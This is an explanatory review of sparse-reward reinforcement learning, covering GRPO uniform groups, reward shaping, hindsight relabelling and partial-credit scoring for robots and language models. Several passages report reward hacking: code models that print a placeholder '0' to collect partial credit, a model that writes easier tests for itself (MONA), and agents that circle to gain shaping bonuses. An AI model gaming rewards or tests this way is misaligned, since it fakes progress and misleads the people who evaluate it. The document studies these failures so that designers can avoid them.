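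All-fail groups, in which every answer to a problem fails, are the more worrying kind. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of such problems and relative performance. But a model that is weaker for any reason will fail more problems, so the correlation does not show that all-fail groups reduced performance.

Sometimes the task reward stays at 0 because the marking is too strict. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long conversations. At first, an answer earned the task reward only if it matched the reference answer exactly. With groups of four, this reward stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. The model could still earn up to 0.2 for correct formatting, so it could learn formatting but not the task.

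They then switched to token-level F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that are in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that are in the answer. By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23, and answers to the same question received different scores.

In one of their examples, the reference answer was "Spotify" and a trained model replied with a correct 14-word sentence containing that word. Exact matching scores this reply 0, which hides the model's ability. Its F1 score is 2 × (1/14 × 1) / (1/14 + 1) = 0.13, which is still low for a correct answer. Changing the reward made learning possible, but the best model's F1 score rose only from 0.119 to 0.131 on one test set and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another.

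### Filtering out uniform groups

Many training systems now try to avoid updating on uniform groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two approaches. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates the answers, throws away the uniform groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. GRESO uses earlier rounds of training to predict which prompts will give uniform groups, so it can skip generating answers to them.

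Koyluoglu compared several ways of choosing problems, using the best learning rate for each. Each batch contained eight groups of eight answers, and training lasted 250 steps. The model's accuracy on 500 new problems was 37.5% before training.

| How the method chooses problems | Uniform groups in the update | Answers generated per step | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 64 | 40.2% |
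| Filter once, before training | 18% | 64 | 41.2% |
| Predict before generating, and keep updating the prediction | 11% | 64 | 42.3% |
| Generate first, then discard (DAPO) | 0% | 137 | 42.5% |

The prediction method sorts problems by how many of the original model's eight attempts passed. It then tracks which difficulty levels currently give mixed results and mostly picks problems from those. It came close to DAPO's accuracy with fewer than half as many answers per step. But the table includes only answers generated during training, and sorting the whole pool beforehand took about 304,000 more, 19 times the 16,000 generated in one training run. The sorting is easier to justify if a laboratory can reuse the results over many runs.

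Removing more uniform groups did not reliably lead to more learning. Koyluoglu tried ten combinations of group size and number of prompts and found no correlation between the share of uniform groups that the prediction method removed and its gain over random choice. The method removed 95.5% of uniform groups and gained 0.9 percentage points with four prompts and 32 answers each, but removed 56.5% and gained 2.1 points with 32 prompts and four answers each. Ten combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they show that the share of uniform groups is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

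In one of Kaddour's experiments, leaving uniform groups out of the update raised GRPO's final error from 6.3% to 29.7%. A small network had to produce an exact sequence of eight binary symbols, which an untrained network does about once in 256 attempts. With groups of 32, the formula predicts that 88% of groups will contain only failures, and Kaddour measured roughly 90%. Kaddour suggests that the uniform groups helped to keep training stable. The algorithm used each batch four times, and after the first pass the penalty for drifting pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour on those prompts. The result may not apply to DAPO, which replaces the missing groups with new ones.

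Filtering also cannot make the model succeed on a problem it never solves. With either Koyluoglu's prediction method or random choice, the model learned to solve an average of about 36 of the 500 test problems that it had previously failed in all 16 attempts, across the ten combinations. Most of these changes were within the variation between repeated runs. The prediction method's advantage came mainly from problems the model already solved some of the time and learned to solve more reliably.

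Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) object in *ExTra* that filtering discards the hard problems from which a model has most to learn. Their method restarts the model from the opening part of a failed answer, chosen because the model wrote it with relatively little uncertainty. As with the Blind Cliffwalk, starting closer to a success shortens the search. Restarting alone raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 points, but it lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points. A bonus for correct answers that differed from earlier ones accounted for more of the full method's improvement.

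### Four methods that stayed at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved at the start. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches leading out from a central point. The model has to write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. It earns 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches, each ten points long.

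They tested four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which restarts from points within an answer and gives credit to a step if it raises the share of continuations that pass.
- Progress rewards, which do something similar but let a different model write the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, so that it tries more varied answers.

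All four methods had a success rate of zero after training, even though VinePPO and progress rewards ran for about five times as long as the others. All four worked on a small version with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

VinePPO and the original progress-reward set-up failed because they judged each intermediate step by whether continuations from it passed. If every continuation fails, every step looks equally bad. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried progress rewards with continuations written by a more capable model, which could solve the hard task 65% or 85% of the time. About half or more of the steps now received a signal, but the trained model often filled its answers with repeated words and still never solved the task. The researchers suspected that the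 two models behaved too differently for one to guide the other usefully.

Adding easier graphs to the training data worked, with no change to the algorithm. But the type of easier graph mattered.

| Easier graphs mixed with the hard ones | What happened on the hard task |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 points | The model learned to solve it |
| 2 branches of 5 points | No improvement; the model often checked only two branches before answering |
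| 5 branches of 2 points | No improvement; the model looked up the endpoint and did not learn to backtrack |
| All three kinds | The model learned to solve it |

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model was solving the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five points reached about 65% on the hard graphs, so the easier problem taught much of what the harder one required. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing all available difficulty levels, since it is hard to know in advance which will help. They tested one model on one family of puzzles and leave open whether the advice holds for mathematics or programming.

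### Can a model learn a task it has never solved?

Researchers often call a problem unsolvable for a model after a fixed number of failures. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), which rewrites hard problems in easier formats, sets that number at 64 and finds that training on such problems directly with GRPO produces little or no progress. But a model with a 4.6% success rate would fail 64 times in a row about 5% of the time. With that success rate, nearly a third of groups of eight attempts would include a success and so give GRPO a training signal.

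The limit on answer length matters too, as the time limit did for robots. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model. *POPE* (2026) allows up to 32,000 tokens when it measures which problems its model cannot solve, to avoid counting unfinished answers as evidence of inability.

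There is also evidence that models can learn tasks at which they almost never or never succeed at the start. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on a string-rewriting puzzle, in which it follows fixed rules to replace groups of letters with single letters until one remains. The model had to finish within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the hardest problems using ordinary steps. At the two hardest levels, the original model failed all 32 test problems, with 1,024 attempts at each.

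The model then trained with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward on only the three easier levels. After thousands of updates, it began to combine several rules into a single valid step and could solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. No successes had been observed on any of those problems at the start of this training, but the model learned the necessary shortcuts from problems where success was possible.

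Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame a similar barrier by temporarily changing the reward. Models had to write programs for a factory game in an unfamiliar language. On one family of problems, a model with 4 billion parameters had no complete success in 128 attempts, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete success still below 1%. They then switched back to pass or fail. Little seemed to happen for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

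Rewarding the share of tests passed helped where VinePPO had not, because two failed answers can pass different shares of the tests. On a harder family of tasks from the same game, however, the rate of complete success stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the temporary reward with practice on easier problems. Practice on pattern matching enabled the model to learn the original family, which also involved finding patterns, but equally difficult practice on number problems did not. This agrees with the star-graph result that easier problems help only if they teach something the hard task needs.

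A model can also learn from failures without using the reward. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model explain what happened in each of its attempts to fix software, then trained it to predict its own explanations. On two tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts, its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29%. These figures are weak evidence of learning on their own, because a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The improvement on a third task, from 2 successes in 64 attempts to a success rate of 12%, is stronger evidence, although the model had already solved that task.

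*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave every answer an advantage of 1, right or wrong. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3 for one model and from 49.0 to 52.0 for another. The first model started very low, so its larger gain may partly reflect learning to present answers in the expected form. Training with real rewards raised the two models to 40.6 and 54.8.

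Whether the model learns from the groups that do carry a signal can depend on the update rule. Kaddour's alternative to GRPO calculates how likely each answer in the group should become, then trains the model towards those probabilities. On a graph-colouring task with Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO's score stayed near zero for 300 steps, while the alternative reached about 0.96 with the same number of answers per prompt. Uniform groups give the alternative no direct signal either, so it must have made better use of the mixed ones.

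These experiments show that a model can learn from a starting success rate of zero, but this seems to be uncommon in ordinary training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their versions from before pass-or-fail training. The trained models finished more answers within the length limit and were right more reliably, but they rarely solved problems that the earlier versions had failed in all eight attempts. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because a large mixed training set returns to any one hard problem too rarely for the model to get through the long period without visible progress that came before sudden success in their experiments.

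## When does rewarding intermediate progress help, and when does it mislead?

If an agent never reaches the goal, its designer can add rewards along the way, for getting closer to the exit, finishing a subtask or passing some of the tests. These rewards give the agent something to learn from before its first success. They can also give the agent more reward for doing something else than for finishing the task.

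### A bonus for going in circles

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, gives an example of how rewarding progress can mislead. A cyclist moves along a row of four positions. Each move earns −1, except that the move from the last position to the goal earns 100. To guide the cyclist, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the last position. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so each forward-and-back pair earns 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, but riding back and forth for 300 moves earns 150.

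Klassen quotes a 1998 report of the same behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy in the small example is to subtract 3 from the reward for each move back. A forward-and-back pair then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

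### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of these additions is

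(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(N−1)(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the final potential Φ(s_N) is 0, shaping therefore subtracts the same constant from every return and doesn't change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, adding any other kind of reward may make a worse policy look best.

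*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. In one example, an agent chooses between an ending with reward 100 and potential 10 and an ending with reward 0 and potential 1,000. Starting from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last move does not solve the problem, because the states just before the two endings could have equally misleading potentials.

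With this condition in place, the agent loses all its progress bonuses by the end. A robot that runs out of time one turn from the exit gets the same total shaping reward as one that never moved. Shaping therefore changes when the reward arrives but adds nothing for partial completion. The change in timing can help Q-learning, which learns from individual steps. It doesn't help GRPO, because all answers to a prompt start from the same state, so shaping changes their total rewards by the same constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

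Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potential added to its values. With a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99, and a potential of 1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0, an ordinary move earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and arrival earns 1 − 1 = 0, so shaping turns the goal reward into a small step penalty. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as keeping the goal reward and starting all values at 1, which is how Koenig avoided aimless wandering.

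A more informative potential can save more work. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if each state's potential equals the return of the best policy from that state. The designer does not know these returns but may be able to estimate them. In one grid world, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time, the estimate is minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, the potential rises with each flag collected. Shaping can therefore reward subtasks without changing the best policy, provided the final potential is 0.

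### When closer is not better

A reward for progress can leave the best policy unchanged and still keep an agent from finding it. Trott and colleagues trained an agent in a small maze, giving it a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if it reached the goal and minus the remaining distance if it didn't. Reaching the goal still earned the most, but in all five runs the agent learned to go down a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. To get out of such a dead end, an agent has to move away from the goal first, which lowers its reward.

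A potential based on straight-line distance would steer the agent towards the same dead end. It would act as a bad initial estimate of the values, which the agent could correct through experience, though this might take a long time.

Trott and colleagues instead ran two attempts from the same starting point and rewarded each for ending far from the other. A failed attempt earns

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to where the other attempt ended).

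If two attempts end in the same dead end four metres from the goal, each earns −4. If one instead ends five metres from the goal but six metres from the dead end, it earns 0, so the agent learns to try other places. The update uses the attempt that ended closer to the goal only if it reached the goal or the two attempts ended near each other. Once the agent reaches the goal reliably, this reward is the same as the sparse one. The method found the goal in all five runs.

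### Relabelling failures as successes

A robot that fails to reach the exit still reaches the place where it stops. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) turns such failures into successful training examples by treating that place as the goal. Success still means reaching the given goal. The policy takes the goal as an input, so the same network can learn to reach many places.

1. Run an episode with some goal g and store every transition with that goal.
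2. For each stored transition, choose k states that the robot reached later in the same episode.
3. Store k more copies of the transition, each with one of those states as its goal.
4. Recalculate the reward of each copy for its new goal, for example 0 if the robot is there and −1 otherwise.
5. Train on the original and relabelled transitions together.

*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the version with k copies, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) uses rewards of 0 and −1. The training algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience collected by a different policy, as Q-learning can.

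In the 2017 experiments, a robot arm learned from success-or-failure rewards to push, slide, and pick up and place objects. The same algorithm failed at these tasks without relabelling. The pick-and-place policy worked well on a physical robot without further training.

*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) shows the difference in a simpler task, in which an agent flips one bit at a time to turn a string of bits into a target string. A deep version of Q-learning learned the task at both 8 and 16 bits with relabelling, but without it learned nothing at 8 bits, even though there are only 256 possible strings.

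Relabelling, as in hindsight replay, works when learning to reach easy goals helps the agent reach the hard one. In the maze where Trott and colleagues tested distance rewards, the agent trained with hindsight replay found the goal in only one of five runs. They suggested that the places it had reached were too different from the goal for its skills to carry over.

Relabelling can also mislead when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier staircase example, the robot falls half the time when it takes the shortcut. If it falls on five of ten attempts, relabelling each attempt with its final position gives five successful trips to the exit and five successful trips to the foot of the stairs. None of the relabelled examples shows a failed attempt to reach the exit. The original examples still do, but mixing in the relabelled ones makes the shortcut look safer than it is.

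Later methods applied relabelling to goals given as images and to experience generated by a learned model of the environment, according to the survey in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026). That paper's own method writes a new instruction to fit the robot's whole path, instead of changing only the destination. When a robot cannot yet solve a task, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels its failed attempts with instructions for the tasks it did accomplish. The robot then trains on those tasks, with the aim of making progress on the original one.

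Written goals make it harder to tell whether a relabelled attempt succeeded. A program can check whether a robot is at a certain position, but an instruction such as "find the cheapest flight" may include claims that nobody has checked. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels failed runs of language-model agents, accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language models agree, each with enough confidence, that the run achieves the goal.

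*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled runs to write notes that help agents with later tasks. Relabelling raised the share of successful runs in the source material for these notes from half to about two-thirds, and the agents' success rates improved on every benchmark tested.

### Choosing which steps to reward

RSIQL, the offline method that Zhang proposed in 2026, keeps the original goal but changes the reward for some of the steps towards it. It first trains a separate value function V̄(s, g), which estimates how close state s is to goal g, and then keeps that function fixed. For each step t of a recorded journey, it compares the current state with the state 25 steps later. If

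V̄(s_(t+25), g) − V̄(s_t, g) > 0.6 × (1 − γ^25) / (1 − γ),

the reward for step t changes from −1 to 0. The journey continues as usual, so the agent still learns from what happens afterwards.

The fraction on the right is the discounted penalty for 25 steps, which is 22.2 when γ = 0.99, so the estimated value has to rise by at least 13.3. If the estimates were exact, 25 steps of direct progress by a robot d steps from the goal would raise the value by 22.2 × γ^(d−25), which is enough only when d is about 75 or less. Differences in value shrink with distance from the goal, so the test for progress has the same weakness as the sparse reward. A higher γ extends the test's range, and errors in the estimates may allow some steps from further away to pass.

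This method can change the best policy because, as Zhang notes, it is not potential-based shaping. Without discounting, a 100-step detour with 80 rewarded steps has a total penalty of 20, which is less than the penalty of 30 for a 50-step route with 20 rewarded steps. Whether the method helps therefore has to be tested empirically. Zhang tested it on two maze tasks and a kitchen task and scored every version by the original success criterion.

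| Steps whose penalty the method removes | Large maze | Ultra maze | Kitchen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline, goal-conditioned IQL) | 53.2 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
| The same number as RSIQL, at random | 49.3 | 31.5 | 35.7 | 38.8 |
| Every step with a recorded state 25 steps later | 46.2 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Steps that pass the progress test (RSIQL) | 79.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 72.6 |

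Nearly all of the gain comes from choosing the right steps. Removing the penalty from randomly chosen steps did not help on average, and removing it from almost every step helped only a little. If nearly every step earns 0, the rewards are almost as uniform as when nearly every step earned −1.

The results on other tasks support this explanation. Over 18 OGBench tasks, RSIQL averaged 51.9, compared with 20.0 for the baseline and 48.3 for HIQL, a method that predicts intermediate goals. RSIQL's average was higher than HIQL's on the nine tasks where the agent received the state directly (60.0 against 47.2), but lower on the nine where it had to learn from images (43.7 against 49.3). Zhang suggests that progress is harder to estimate from images. The baseline and HIQL scores come from earlier published tests, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table.

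### When the final result is enough

An outcome reward covers only the final result, whereas a process reward covers individual steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that the advantage of process rewards over outcome rewards can be modest in offline learning.

Suppose a dataset contains n journeys of H steps and records only the total reward of each. Their method looks for a reward for every state and action such that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary offline algorithm. For any given policy, filling in the rewards changes the estimated return by at most a constant times

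H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one.

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the data match the policy. For each state and action at each step, we divide how often the policy takes that action there by how often the data contain it, and C is the largest of these ratios. The basic version of the theorem guarantees that the offline algorithm finds a good policy only if C is reasonably small for every policy the algorithm might choose.

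The data do not have to contain whole routes in the right proportions. A robot might collect data by flipping a coin at each of 20 junctions in a row, where both turnings lead to the next junction. The best policy takes each of its turnings twice as often as the robot did, so C = 2. But the best complete route appears in the data only once per 2^20 journeys, about once in a million. If each turning adds its own amount to the total, the algorithm can work out what each is worth without having seen the best route.

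Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much data an agent needs when it learns only from each journey's total reward. To come within ε of the best return, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² journeys, where H is the number of steps in each, compared with a known lower limit of H³/ε² when every step has a reward. For 20-step journeys, that is about 20 times as many, ignoring constants.

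The picture changes if the outcome is 1 only when every step is right. Imagine a lock with 20 switches that opens only when all of them are set correctly, and a log of attempts with random settings. C is still 2, but all but about one in a million attempts end with the same 0. Ren and Xie proved that the expected shortfall from the best policy, in the worst case, is at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

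With H = 20, getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 attempts. If the log showed which switches were right, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

The lock's reward can also be written as a sum, with 0 for the first 19 switches and 1 or 0 for the last. But the last reward depends on the earlier switches, so the state would have to record whether they were all right. Random attempts almost never reach the state "19 correct so far", so C would be about a million. The Blind Cliffwalk has the same problem. The reassuring result therefore applies when separate steps add to the total and the data cover them, not when one mistake in a long chain loses the whole reward.

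Jia and colleagues also examined how to turn outcomes into process rewards. One option is to reward an action by its advantage, meaning how much it raises the expected return of some policy. They proved that the advantage of any policy works as a process reward, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Potential-based shaping helps to explain why. An action's advantage is the average of

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

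where V is the value under the chosen policy. This is the original reward plus shaping, with V as the potential. Rewarding the Q-value itself leaves out the subtraction, so an agent can collect reward repeatedly for staying in a promising position, like the cyclist riding back and forth.

The choice of policy still matters for learning. If that policy never succeeds, V is 0 everywhere and the advantage adds nothing to the original reward, as in the star-graph experiment in the previous section.

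### Paying for part of a program

Models have exploited rewards for partial results in several documented programming cases. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Lua programs, giving a reward of 1 for passing all tests and, in one experiment, 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. With this partial reward, the models often described their program as a draft and ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0". They solved fewer problems completely than a comparison model from the same project.

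Printing "0" as a placeholder can have a higher expected reward than a serious attempt. Suppose a pass earns 1, a wrong answer 0.2 and a crash 0, and a serious attempt passes 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and crashes 50% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, less than the guaranteed 0.2 for the placeholder. With these rewards, the placeholder does better whenever the chance of passing is less than a quarter of the chance of crashing. This is most likely early in training, when partial credit seems most useful.

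Shrinking the partial reward does not necessarily help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight programs crash and one prints "0", that program gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 0.2 or 0.01. A correct program would get the same advantage if the other seven crashed.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives larger rewards for early stages: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 0.4 more for the share of tests passed. The schedule addresses the common failures of crashing and printing nothing, but a program that only prints "0" would earn at least 0.6.

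*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) scores partial results far below complete ones. An unfinished program gets −10, plus 0.1 for each expected message in its output, such as "loaded data". With five stages, it can earn at most −9.5. The messages are only indirect evidence of progress, since a program can print "loaded data" without loading any.

How safe it is to reward the share of tests passed depends on who writes the tests. In *MONA* (2025), a model wrote tests and then code, and its main reward for the code was the share of those tests that passed. A model can increase this share by writing easier tests, and ordinary reinforcement learning led to this kind of exploitation over the two steps. The MONA method avoided it by preventing later rewards from influencing how the model learned to write tests.

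Even with fixed tests, the share passed can be a poor guide. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding this share with a pass-or-fail reward, keeping everything else the same. Training ran for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16. RLOO is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation.

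| Model and algorithm | One attempt, pass or fail | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, pass or fail | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

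In the first of these comparisons, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared later. Partial credit also did not help the model solve a different set of problems. The two training runs had the same outcome on 97% of the 3,521 training problems, and each run solved about half of the other 97 problems.

Li and colleagues then examined 392 problems for which no answer in the group passed all the tests but a stronger model had found a correct solution. They made one small update using partial credit, which barely increased the model's probability of producing that solution. Some answers in a group pushed the model towards the solution and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled.

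One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by the number at each position. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became too large and it ran out of time. Another program used a better method but failed every test because of a small error. Partial credit reinforced the first program and discouraged the second.

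To see how common this was, they had a language model sort failed programs into near misses, which needed only small repairs, and dead ends, which used an unsuitable method. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 (36.5%) had a dead end that passed more tests than any near miss. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. These figures depend on the language model's judgement, but the update experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on it.

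### What makes partial credit useful

The factory-game experiment in the previous section shows that the same kind of reward can help. Sun and colleagues gave their model partial credit for a short period and then returned to pass-or-fail rewards, which enabled it to learn problems it had never solved. Li and colleagues also switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, after 256 steps, but found no clear benefit.

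One likely reason for the difference is how much the models needed partial credit. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, both training runs solved three-quarters of the training problems at least once, so a pass-or-fail reward already gave the models successes to learn from on most problems. The amount of practice may also have mattered, since Li and colleagues' model returned to each problem only about 14 times over 768 steps, whereas Sun and colleagues concentrated on one family of problems. Sun and colleagues' success also came long after the switch, which suggests partial credit is most useful for producing the first few successes that a pass-or-fail reward can build on.

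Partial credit also has to rank failed attempts by how useful they are for reaching the goal. A designer can test this before training by continuing or repairing a sample of failed attempts and checking whether those with more credit succeed more often. RSIQL's progress test seems to have ranked attempts this way in the mazes, but the share of tests passed often did not in Li and colleagues' problems.

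A large partial reward can encourage the agent to stop early. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive because the agent keeps no bonus for unfinished work. With any other partial reward, the designer has to compare the reward for a guaranteed partial result with the expected reward from a serious attempt at the agent's current success rate, as in the calculation for printing "0". The agent should also have no control over the evidence of its progress, such as the tests it must pass or the messages that mark a stage as complete.

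Exploitation is easier to notice if researchers record partial and complete success separately. In the *Agnostics* experiment, the average partial reward rose clearly faster than the average reward for passing all the tests.

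## How far apart can partial credit and full success be?

Partial credit is also a common way to score an agent after training. A robot that completes three of four subtasks in every episode scores 75 out of 100, even though it never finishes the whole task. The success rate for a given average score depends on whether the missed subtasks are concentrated in a few episodes or spread over all of them.

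### The Franka Kitchen task

Franka Kitchen is a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm has to leave several objects in the right state. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Franka Kitchen*, lists seven possible subtasks: turning either of two burner knobs, switching on the light, opening either of two cabinets, opening the microwave and moving the kettle. The reward at each step equals the number of subtasks the robot completes in that step. A subtask counts as complete when the object's joints are within a distance of 0.3 of their target values. By default, an episode stops after 280 steps, or earlier if the robot finishes everything.

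The usual version has four target subtasks, so an episode's return is a whole number from 0 to 4. Fu and colleagues, who included the task in D4RL, map a return of 4 to a score of 100, which makes each subtask worth 25 points. *ROAD* (2026) still scores the task from 0 to 4.

D4RL provides three sets of human demonstrations for offline learning. The figures below come from the Farama Foundation's dataset pages *Complete*, *Partial* and *Mixed*.

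| Dataset | Episodes | Steps | Target subtasks | What the demonstrations contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 4,209 | Microwave, kettle, light switch, slide cabinet | All four targets, in order |
| Partial | 621 | 156,560 | Microwave, kettle, light switch, slide cabinet | Various subtasks, with some stretches that complete all four targets |
| Mixed | 621 | 156,560 | Microwave, kettle, bottom burner, light switch | Various subtasks, but never all four targets together |

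An agent that learns from the "mixed" dataset has to combine pieces of different episodes, because no single demonstration solves the task. An agent that copied one demonstration exactly would complete at most three targets, so it could score 75 with a success rate of zero.

Fu and colleagues found that behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, scored 33.8 on "complete" and 47.5 on "mixed". Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the data, scored 43.8 and 51.0. An agent can therefore earn a fair amount of partial credit without training on a complete demonstration, since "mixed" contains none. Both methods scored higher on "mixed", but it is about 37 times as large as "complete" and has a different set of targets, so the comparison does not show that incomplete demonstrations are better.

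### The success rates that fit a given score

Let k be the number of equally weighted subtasks, m the average share of them that the robot completes, and S the success rate. Each complete success counts as 1 in the average and every other attempt counts as at least 0, so S cannot be larger than m.

The lower limit comes from counting what is missing. The robot leaves an average of k(1 − m) subtasks undone per episode. Every failed episode leaves at least one undone, so the share of failed episodes, 1 − S, is at most k(1 − m). Together, the two limits are

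max(0, km − (k − 1)) ≤ S ≤ m.

A policy that completes either all subtasks or none reaches the upper limit, while a policy that never misses more than one subtask reaches the lower limit, as long as that limit is above zero.

| Kitchen score | Average subtasks completed | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 50 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 75 | 3 | 0% | 75% |
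| 90 | 3.6 | 60% | 90% |
| 95 | 3.8 | 80% | 95% |

A Kitchen score of 75 or less doesn't guarantee even one complete success. CQL's 51.0 on "mixed" is consistent with any success rate from 0 to 51%. RSIQL, the 2026 method that adds rewards for estimated progress, scored 69.3 on "partial" and 63.8 on "mixed". If those scores are average shares of completed subtasks, as in the original scoring, both are consistent with a success rate of zero. Because the original reward counts subtasks, Zhang trained RSIQL in the kitchen with a sparser reward, kept only for the maximum level of completion. That may make complete successes more likely, but it doesn't change the range of success rates consistent with a given final score.

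Partial credit and full success can be much further apart in long tasks. With 50 subtasks, a robot can score 98 without ever succeeding, by missing one subtask every time. Only a score of 99 or more guarantees that it succeeds at least half the time.

### What failed episodes contribute

If f is the average partial credit of the failed episodes, then

m = S + (1 − S)f.

Two tasks can therefore have the same partial score and very different success rates if their failures differ. Recent examples come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in which simulated robots carry out household tasks. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks. Its main measure, the Q-score, is the fraction of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end of an episode, averaged over episodes and then over tasks. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning 2025 entry, notes that the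 organisers also record full success but do not use it for ranking.

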